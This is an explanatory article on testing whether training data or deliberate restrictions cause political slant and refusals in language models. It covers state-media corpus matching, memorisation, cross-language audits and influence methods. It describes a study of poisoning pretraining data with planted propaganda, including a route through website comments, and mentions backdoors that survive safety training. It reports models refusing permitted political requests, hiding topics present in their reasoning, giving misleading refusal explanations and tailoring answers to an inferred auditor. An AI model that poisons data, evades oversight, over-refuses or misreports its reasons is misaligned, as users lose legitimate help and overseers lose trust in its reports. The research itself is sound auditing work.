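Court cases can produce the best evidence, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal records. A complaint alone is only an allegation, such as Reddit's claim in a June 2025 lawsuit that Anthropic had unlawfully trained its models on Reddit users' data. That same month, in a separate case brought by authors, a federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The judge also noted that the company had kept copies after deciding not to train on them, so a file on a developer's servers isn't necessarily part of a corpus. Most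 of these cases concern copyright and older models. They seldom deal with political content, though internal messages about why a company removed a source would be unusually strong evidence of intent.

None of these methods can show by itself that particular text changed a model's behaviour.

| Method | Claim it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tokenizer merges | Certain languages or code are in the corpus, and in roughly what proportions | The tokenizer may have learned from other text |
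| Unusual tokens | Certain phrases were common in what the developer collected | The developer may have removed them before training the model |
| Memorisation test | The model was trained on some copy of a passage | It can't identify the copy, and failure means little |
| Membership inference | The model was trained on a document or dataset | Unreliable for pretraining data, and tokenizer tests concern only the tokenizer |
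| Knowledge-gap test | The model was trained on information about a subject | It doesn't show why the model withholds an answer |
| Crawler records and licensing deals | Material may be in the corpus | Access doesn't prove use |
| Court records | Material is in the corpus, the model was trained on it, or someone intended a restriction | Few cases concern political content |

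## Testing whether the training data explain the behaviour

Even if a model can recite a passage of Chinese state media, the passage may not have made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Four kinds of test can connect training text to behaviour, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the investigator compares | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The slant of a corpus and the slant of a model's answers | An open corpus and black-box access | Different corpora often lean the same way |
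| Comparison across languages | One model's answers to the same question in two languages | Black-box access | Texts in two languages differ in many ways |
| Further training | A model with and without extra training on the suspect text | The weights and the text | The model gets the text in one late, concentrated dose |
| Training from scratch | Two models trained with and without the text | A full corpus and a lot of computing power | Usually affordable only for small models |

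The correlation of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found in open models is the weakest kind of evidence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a government's control of its news media affects models that the government doesn't regulate in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They combined the first three tests with a corpus search and a memorisation test. Five of their six studies concern China, and the last covers 37 other countries.

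### Matching a corpus to state media

The team started with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles that some of the same researchers had earlier traced to scripts from the central government. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. The team compared both with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text.

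Web pages rarely contain a whole copied article and nothing else, so the team looked for shared five-word sequences and scored the overlap using cosine similarity. In its simplest form, this is the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two documents' sequence totals. If a page has 400 five-word sequences, an article has 100, and they share 40, the similarity is 40 ÷ √(400 × 100), or 0.2. The team counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of the pairs, and the other in 95%.

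About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, so an investigator who searched for state media by web address would have missed most of them.

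Waight and colleagues point out that the matched documents outnumber Chinese Wikipedia pages by about 41 to 1. But they counted state media wherever its wording appeared, and Wikipedia only by web address. When they matched Wikipedia by wording too, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is the fairer figure.

This study strongly supports the claim that the material is in the corpus, at least for CulturaX. However, many matched documents share only a few passages with a state article, and many are web pages that combine unrelated items. Chinese officials, companies and ordinary users all repeat standard political phrases, so some of the matched documents may have no propaganda purpose. A critic's article that quoted a long passage from a speech by Xi would also match.

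### Completing the state's phrases

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training corpora, so the second study tested the companies' models for memorised text. The team used a regression to pick out 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that are typical of the rest. It then gave five models the first ten words of each phrase, and counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one took fewer than four changes per ten characters.

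The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the general phrases. Political slogans might be easy to guess, so the researchers counted how many ways each opening continues in CulturaX. They found a single continuation for 6% of the state openings, compared with 44% of the general ones, so the state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess.

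This is good evidence that the developers trained their models on text containing these phrases. The models could still have learned the phrases from foreign news reports or academic articles that quote Chinese officials.

Finding a site's pages in a web archive does not show that a model will reproduce them. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for propaganda sites linked to the Russian and Chinese states, then gave opening sentences to the version of Llama 3.1 405B without post-training. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from Russia's RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although the archive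 held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

The archive also contained many pages from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China websites, but the ones the researchers checked were empty. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. An entry in Common Crawl's index therefore doesn't prove that the archive contains the page's text.

DFRLab also found that the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It predicts that these pages will almost certainly skew future models, but the search doesn't support such confidence. Each monthly release of the archive has roughly two billion pages, and nearly all of the Pravda pages are too recent for Llama 3.1 to have learned from them.

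### Training a model on scripted news

The third study by Waight and colleagues tests directly whether state media can change a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese in pretraining, and continued its pretraining on one of three corpora:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
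- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with likely state media removed

Each corpus supplied up to 64,000 training examples, and the team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. Each copy then received the same short post-training in English so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a Llama model that had not received the extra pretraining.

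After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answers were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had no effect. The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

The control corpora show that neither Chinese text in general nor Chinese newspaper text in general has the same effect as scripted news. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the model trained on 64,000 examples from CulturaX. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

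The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B.

For these two models, this is good evidence that the training text changed the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, whose training data contain state media scattered among trillions of other words. Llama was trained on the scripted articles just before its post-training, and text used late in training tends to influence models more. The gap between scripted and unscripted news may also exist simply because the scripted articles discussed national leaders more often, since the topics used for matching were as broad as "local politics". The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

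The same design would work for questions about a single person. An investigator could train copies of an open-weight model on either official articles about Liu Xiaobo or independent articles of the same length and date, then ask each copy who he was.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

The Llama experiment suggests a test for commercial models. If they also learned from state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether a leader is a dictator or whether a parliament is a "rubber stamp".

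The team translated every answer into the other language and showed each pair in one language only, so that nobody could tell which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They picked the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8% of the time, about chance, when it wasn't. The team had preregistered this test.

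The researchers used language models as judges to extend the comparison to three more models and to 828 questions about six countries. The gap was wider in the larger models. For questions about China, the judges rated the response to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

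In the fifth study, the researchers used questions from real people to check whether their own blunt wording had produced the result. They took 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. But the researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a request about Chinese politics, and about half of those requests are for essays or other texts rather than answers.

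Both studies give only indirect evidence that training text changed the behaviour of commercial models. Ordinary people writing in Chinese may write more favourably about China than people writing in English do, without any instruction from the state. Developers may also do most of their post-training in English, which could make a model's English answers more guarded about any government with a poor human rights record.

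Comparing a model's answers in simplified and traditional Chinese could help show whether training data explain its behaviour, because people in Taiwan and Hong Kong write mainly in traditional characters. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a test using 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered each in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and the results differed by model and language. But a small difference between the scripts wouldn't rule out influence from state media, since training Llama on simplified Chinese also changed its answers in traditional Chinese.

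Live web search can also produce a language gap. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, and found that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to be exposed to such claims. Several of these chatbots can search the web before answering, so they may have found the claims online rather than learned them in training.

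### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

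This is a correlation, so it gives only modest support to the claim that training text changed the behaviour. English-language writers may be especially harsh about repressive governments, which would create the same gap even if the text in the national language were neutral. The team therefore repeated the test with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the reference. Countries without a free press may also have less text online, and a model trained on little text in a language may default to bland praise.

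The study didn't check how much state media the corpora in these languages contain. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides some evidence on this, using a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. It reports that state media make up a substantial share of all web data in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur.

### Why no single study is decisive

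Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains all six of their results. They acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, some of them innocent.

This argument is reasonable because the studies have different weaknesses. The corpus search can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic used the text, but the completed phrases suggest that they did. The Llama experiment shows an effect on opinions, which neither of those results does. It can't establish the same effect in commercial models, but their answers differ between languages as the experiment would lead us to expect. Any explanation of that difference based on patriotic Chinese writers would also have to account for why scripted news changed Llama's answers more than ordinary Chinese web pages did.

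Still, the last three studies depend on differences between languages, so a flaw in that method would weaken all of them. No study compares a commercial model with a copy trained without state media, which only the model's developer could produce.

The studies also can't separate the effects of what a government adds to the web from the effects of what it removes. A model might repeat the official view of Liu Xiaobo because its training data included scripted articles about him, or because censors deleted the pages that defended him.

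The six studies offer almost no evidence about whether anyone intended the result. Chinese officials wrote the scripts to influence readers, and the researchers believe the effect on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional. If they are right, the slant in models such as GPT-4o is an inherited bias.

### The same tests on newer models

The paper's models are old, but the team has repeated studies two, four and six on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main results held. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of this increase may be due to a system prompt, given only to the newer models, that told them to continue the text without comment.

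*Model Audit* describes a comparison between Chinese and English that uses nine newer models and a panel of judge models. The original study used one judge from each company to assess that company's models. A panel makes it less likely that one judge's bias decides the result.

The newer version of the 37-country test leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, although the original kept them. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek's model refused the most sensitive questions, the comparison omits the answers that would have been most informative.

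Comparing a model's answers across languages cannot detect a bias that is equally strong in every language. In the original paper, GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to be more favourable to China than its own for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other as well as with themselves. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into scores. A score of 4 is expected to beat a score of 1 in 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons. Each combination of model and language gets its own score, so a model that is favourable in both languages scores high in both.

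### Training with and without the text

The strongest test is to train two models from scratch on data that differ only in the suspect text. *Deep Ignorance* did this for hazardous biology, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) did it for opinions. Graf and colleagues wrote short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, then trained models of five sizes on ordinary web text with and without these texts mixed in.

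To measure the effect, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted company or to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, before and after post-training on example answers that contained none of that text.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
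|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Because each pair of models differed only in the planted text, the table shows that this text caused the preference. Even when it made up only one token in 100,000, it had a clear effect on the larger models. Post-training removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models than in the smaller ones. These figures are for texts laid out like a conversation with a chatbot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, no measurable effect survived post-training in the largest model.

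The percentages understate how artificial the added text was. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is roughly 520,000 tokens. These came from only 40 short texts, so the training data must have repeated each one a few hundred times. A model's opinions about aircraft makers are also easier to change than its opinions about China, because a corpus already contains a great deal of conflicting text about China.

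These results seem to conflict with the Llama experiment, in which the slant survived post-training. The difference is probably due in part to language. Waight and colleagues post-trained on English examples, then asked their questions in Chinese. When they translated the examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Both experiments therefore fit the idea that post-training covers up much of what pretraining taught, especially when the post-training is in the same language as the questions.

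The surviving effect shrank in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, but larger commercial models had wider gaps between Chinese and English. Developers may do too little post-training in Chinese to remove the slant, or something other than state media may cause much of the gap. Nobody has trained a large enough pair of models to find out.

Other experiments suggest that the content of post-training matters more than the amount. OLMo 3's political stances kept the same direction throughout post-training, while ten censored answers were enough to make a small Qwen model avoid the subject of Taiwan. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger phrase) survived later safety training. If the trigger never appears in the post-training examples, the model isn't trained to ignore it.

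The same paper estimates how easily propaganda could reach a corpus through comments on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the web pages in a sample from Common Crawl. About 72% of the simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so getting 250 comments into the corpus would mean targeting roughly 190,000 pages. The figure of 250 comes from an earlier study of backdoors, and changing a model's opinion may take more comments. The simulation shows that the route is open but doesn't establish that any government has used it.

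### Estimating the influence of a single document

Retraining a model without each document in turn is impractical because a corpus has billions of documents. Influence methods instead estimate the effect of removing a document. Training on a document shifts the model's weights slightly in a direction that makes the document more probable. If this is similar to the direction that would make a given answer more probable, training on the document made that answer more likely.

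In a hypothetical model with only two weights, training on an official article about Liu Xiaobo changes the weights by +2 and −1. The answer "Liu Xiaobo was a criminal" becomes more probable as the weights move by +3 and +1. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is positive, so the article made the answer more likely. Training on a biography from a human rights group changes the weights by −1 and +2, which gives (−1) × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1, so the biography made the answer slightly less likely.

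The simplest methods add up such products over several copies of the model saved during training. Influence functions use only the finished model, and correct for the fact that a change in one weight alters the effect of changing others. With *g* for the two directions and *H* for a matrix that describes these interactions, a document's estimated influence is:

- influence ≈ *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

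For a large model, *H* is far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The scores are better for ranking documents than for measuring their effects.

All of these methods need both the weights and the documents. Calculating one document's direction takes about as much computing as training on it once. With a fully open model, an investigator can score any document in the corpus, but usually has to narrow down the candidates with a search first. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, an investigator can score a suspected document but can't confirm that the model was trained on it, so the score measures only the effect the document would have. When outsiders have only black-box access, only the developer can do the calculation.

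Influence scores can also be misleading when many documents have the same content. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a scripted article, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy may score close to zero even if together they determine the model's answer. It therefore makes more sense to score state media in groups, for example with scripted articles in one group and unscripted articles on the same events in another. The investigator can then check the result by training small models with and without the highest-scoring group.

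## Telling a deliberate restriction from an inherited bias

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial chatbots or calculate influence scores for them, but anyone can ask a chatbot questions. The answers may confirm or contradict what the documents and data suggest.

Investigators can learn very little about the cause of a refusal from a single example, so they repeat the request, changing one feature at a time, such as the subject, the language or the model.

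| Comparison | Result that points to a restriction | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and harmless questions about one country | Refusals mainly on the sensitive questions | The training data had little text on those subjects |
| The same question in two languages | Similar refusals in both | The model carries a habit from one language to the other |
| Models whose makers are under different laws | Refusals mainly where the law demands them | Different training data, customers or technical skill |
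| Releases from before and after a rule | More refusals after the rule, with no change in foreign models | Other changes between the releases |
| The same model on its maker's service and elsewhere | More refusals on the maker's service | Different settings or versions |

The last comparison can locate a restriction but can't rule one out, because a restriction in the weights would appear on both services.

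### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu combined the first four comparisons. They took their questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though they had fewer than 100 for Ernie Bot. Four of the models were Chinese and five were American. DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025, and the other seven from 2023.

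In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. The other Chinese models showed much the same pattern, which fits the priority China's content standard gives to subversion and separatism.

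Wrong answers are less clear evidence. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers and 18% of Ernie Bot's were completely inaccurate, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's. Some of these answers disputed the question. For example, one model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point or made something up. One model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, even though Pan and Xu's full question was "Please tell me about the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo".

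The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, but this is weak evidence of censorship because DeepSeek's answers, excluding refusals, were about as long as GPT-4's.

### A difference of differences

A Chinese model might refuse more questions than an American one because it is more cautious or less capable in general. To test this, an investigator can compare how much each model's refusal rate rises between harmless and sensitive questions. Here is the calculation with invented figures:

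| | Sensitive questions | Harmless questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| American model | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

The difference of differences is 35 − 2, or 33 percentage points. General caution would raise both of the Chinese model's rates, so the first subtraction largely removes its effect. If the sensitive questions were harder to answer, the American model would also refuse more of them, and the second subtraction accounts for that.

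Pan and Xu make this argument with 30 of their 145 questions, which they judged less sensitive and checked by searching for the topics on Baidu, a censored search engine. These include questions about Xi Jinping, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the social credit system. The Chinese models refused these 30 much less often than the full set, and the gap between Chinese and American models was smaller. This comparison understates the contrast because the full set includes the 30. If DeepSeek refused none of the 30, for instance, its overall refusal rate of about 36% would mean it refused about 46% of the other 115.

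This is good evidence against explanations based on general ability or commercial priorities. It is weaker evidence against inherited bias, because censors remove material on sensitive subjects from the web, and a model trained on the censored text could do badly on those subjects alone.

All the models that the researchers tested in both languages refused more in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones in English. Habits learned from Chinese text might still have carried over into English, since training Llama on scripted Chinese news also affected its answers in other languages. But text missing from the training data should mostly produce ignorance and invented answers, not refusals. Most of the refusals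 therefore probably came from post-training or filters, while censored training data could explain more of the wrong answers.

ChatGLM allows a rough comparison over time. The version in the study came out before China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. The American models' refusal rates hardly changed over the same period. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain its openness. Successive releases from a single company would make a better test.

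The researchers say their study, which is observational and covers each model at only one time, can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They also accept that training data and engineering choices may explain part of the gap. They sent their questions through APIs, so the results may not match what users of the apps see. In manual tests, they found restrictions on whole conversations and on accounts. Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes suggested a change of subject and then erased the previous conversation.

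### Why the DeepSeek studies disagree

Other researchers have studied DeepSeek's models in more detail, with very different results. In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) measured how far a model's answers differ from those of other models. They had GPT-4o write 100 sensitive questions about China, then put them to R1 on both DeepSeek's website and Amazon's cloud service AWS, and to other companies' models. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored the answers from 1 (neutral or direct) to 10 (strongly biased, evasive or censored), and a separate program compared the answers' meanings.

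| Study | Model and service | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | R1 | 2,880 questions on 96 sensitive subjects, in English | Censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 subjects |
| Naseh and colleagues | V3 on Microsoft's Azure | 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors | Censored 13% |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 through DeepSeek's programming interface | 646 topics in Chinese | 12 blocked, and 72 answers that avoided the topic |
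| Arbabi and Kerschbaum | R1 on DeepSeek's website and on AWS | 100 questions about China | Unusual answers on the website only |

The 13% figure for V3 comes from prompts that Naseh and colleagues kept only if R1 censored them, so R1's rate on that set is 100% by design. Selecting prompts that V3 censored might instead make R1 look like the more open model. But R1 builds on V3, so the two share their pretraining. If that pretraining had caused the censorship, V3 should have censored far more than 13% of the prompts. Later training is therefore a more likely source of most of R1's restrictions.

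The same selection affects the researchers' comparison of languages, because they chose prompts that were censored in English. R1 censored 99.6% of these prompts in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi might mean that DeepSeek did less post-training in those languages, or that translation made some prompts less sensitive.

Qiu and colleagues found few outright blocks but many evasive answers. On 72 topics, about 11% of the total, R1's written reasoning contained at least one of the topic's words but its final answer contained none. These topics mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Because the subject came up in the reasoning, ignorance is unlikely to explain its absence from the answer.

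The team found no such gaps on 20 unrelated topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. This is weaker support than it seems, because if 11% of answers avoided the subject whatever it was, a test of 20 topics would still find no gaps about one time in ten.

The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and looked for words in it that were missing from R1's real answer. They conclude that R1 suppresses terms such as "transparency" and "objective". But V3 may have treated the reasoning as a text to review. The missing words also include "review", "suggestion" and "improve", which suggests that some of the difference comes from the method.

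Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually skipped its reasoning when it censored, whereas Qiu and colleagues received reasoning on all but 12 topics. The earlier study's high rates came from the full R1, and its distilled models censored almost nothing, so the higher rates can't be due to smaller, distilled models with stricter moderation, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. The choice of topics may explain the difference better. Qiu and colleagues' 646 topics include many milder ones about the pandemic, culture and technology, and they asked R1 only to "comment on this social issue in China". Running the same questions in both set-ups would show how much this matters.

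Arbabi and Kerschbaum's result suggests that the restriction is in DeepSeek's website, not R1's weights. On AWS, R1 showed no unusual bias, and on 100 questions about American politics it behaved like the other models on both services. They found a similar contrast at Meta, whose chatbot was evasive about the company while the open version of the same model was not. They attribute such contrasts to alignment, but alignment in the weights would affect the model on every service. A system prompt, a filter or a different version of the model would explain the contrast better.

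Naseh and colleagues report that R1's restrictions persist when people run it privately. This conflicts less than it seems to with Arbabi and Kerschbaum's finding of no unusual bias. They counted a model as biased only if its average score differed from the others' by more than 2.81 times the normal spread between models, so a model could refuse some questions and still fall within that range.

Most plausibly, R1's weights contain some restrictions and DeepSeek's own service adds more. This also fits the blocking that Ablove and colleagues saw in the service's web traffic. The studies used different questions, so it is unclear how much each layer contributes. To find out why DeepSeek avoids Liu Xiaobo, an investigator should put the same questions to the same model version on both services on the same day.

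### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, published the best recent test in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, researchers asked each of ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders, offices and governments in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent all the requests in English from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' content filters.

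On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45%, as Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, points out. These are the rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
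| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Two American models show gaps as large as DeepSeek's, and Claude's is larger. Llama, made by the American company Meta, refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. A refusal to criticise Xi is therefore poor evidence that a model's maker is following Chinese law. Investigators who test only Chinese models can easily miss this.

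The results also make it less likely that local speech laws directly cause the refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Text about Taiwan often treats its politics as sensitive, and the model may have learned to be cautious from that.

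Google makes both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and both are subject to the same laws, yet Pro refused 30% of requests about the restrictive places and Flash refused none. A company-wide policy is therefore an unlikely explanation. A difference in training seems more likely, though that difference could be accidental.

The models declined requests for opinions equally often for both groups of places, 41% of the time. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Llama never recommended supporting a restrictive one, and it usually cited human rights. So a model can refuse to write a flyer against a government without favouring it, which makes state propaganda a poor explanation for Llama's refusals.

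The models' own explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince on the grounds that it couldn't criticise "any other specific political leader", but produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which shows that the model associates the subject with the law, but not that Google told it to enforce the law.

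The Oversight Board says it can't determine the causes, which might include biased training data, alignment, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. The ten places differ in more than their speech laws. For example, there is much less English-language text about Cambodia's king than about Trump. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models, so the percentages may be out of date.

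### Safety or politics

Protecting the user is another possible reason for a model to refuse to write a flyer. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the place concerned, so it was reasonable to expect that someone would hand out the flyer there. In Thailand, that person could go to prison. Limericks carry less of that risk, and most of the models refused them less often than flyers. Safety therefore probably explains some of the difference in refusal rates.

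One way to tell censorship from a safety refusal is to remove the harmful part of a request and keep its subject. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* does this with 3,600 prompts, half derived from censored tweets and half from a set of prompts about China that the researchers adapted to other countries. GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics and put them into a mild question, "Can you answer questions about...?" The paper counts a refusal of this question as censorship because no harmful request remains.

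The refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 38.7% to 4.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The paper singles out two models as actively applying censorship: Llama 3.1 8B, which still refused 26.7% of the mild questions, and "DeepSeek R1", which refused 11.8%.

Neither result is convincing. About 87% of Llama's replies to the mild questions were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the paper's calculation excluded them. Llama refused only 3.5% of the questions. The "DeepSeek R1" in the test is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, the same model censored only 0.15% of the prompts that R1 censors, so its refusals are unlikely to reflect R1's political restrictions.

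The method also has a more general weakness. A topic such as terrorism may sound dangerous even without the original request, so a model's refusal to discuss it may not be political. A model that says it can answer questions about Liu Xiaobo may still refuse the next question about him.

Naseh and colleagues instead compare refusals across models from different companies. They call a refusal "global" if models from different companies share it, as with instructions for hacking, and "local" if only one model refuses. The distinction matters because an earlier public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects contained many requests that were harmful in themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Anyone who used that set to measure Chinese censorship would have counted many ordinary safety refusals as censorship. The team therefore removed from its own set every prompt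 that any of three American models flagged as unsafe.

This method treats any request that the American models refuse as a safety matter. In the Oversight Board's results, several American models refused to criticise Xi, so a test of this kind could discard that request as unsafe even though many people would consider the refusal political.

Matched requests about different countries, like those Liu and colleagues used, avoid part of the problem. They work best when each request carries the same risk to the user. If a user who says he is a student in Australia asks for a short biography of a jailed dissident, there is little danger whether the dissident is Chinese or Russian. If the model answers only about the Russian, safety is unlikely to be the reason.

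### Wording and chance

Pan and Xu note that a model may respond differently to Ai Weiwei "the artist" and Ai Weiwei "the pro-democracy activist". Their question used the second description. They used the same wording for every model, so the comparison between models is fair, but the refusal rates might change with different wording.

The result of a test also depends on the type of request. The Oversight Board would have found no gap between permissive and restrictive places if it had measured only refusals to give opinions. In both groups of places, the models refused more than 90% of its requests for material that justified or depicted violence, and a test can't detect a political pattern when a model refuses nearly everything.

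Chatbots' answers also vary by chance, so a single reply proves little. A model that refuses a question half the time will refuse it five times in a row in about one of every 32 sets of five tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a flyer about Turkey's president four times out of five and one about Xi five times out of five, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference between five refusals about Xi and none about Trump is much harder to explain by chance.

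Repeating a question doesn't replace asking more questions. Pan and Xu's 100 conversations give a precise refusal rate for each question, but the study covers only 145 questions. The standard error for the difference between two models is about 3.4 percentage points. The choice of questions could easily explain why DeepSeek's refusal rate was less than 5 points above Ernie Bot's, but not why it was 36 points above GPT-3.5's.

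### Models that adapt to the questioner

A model may also change its answer to suit the person it infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with 30,990 answers from six models (*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*). They used three common sets of political questions, including survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans.

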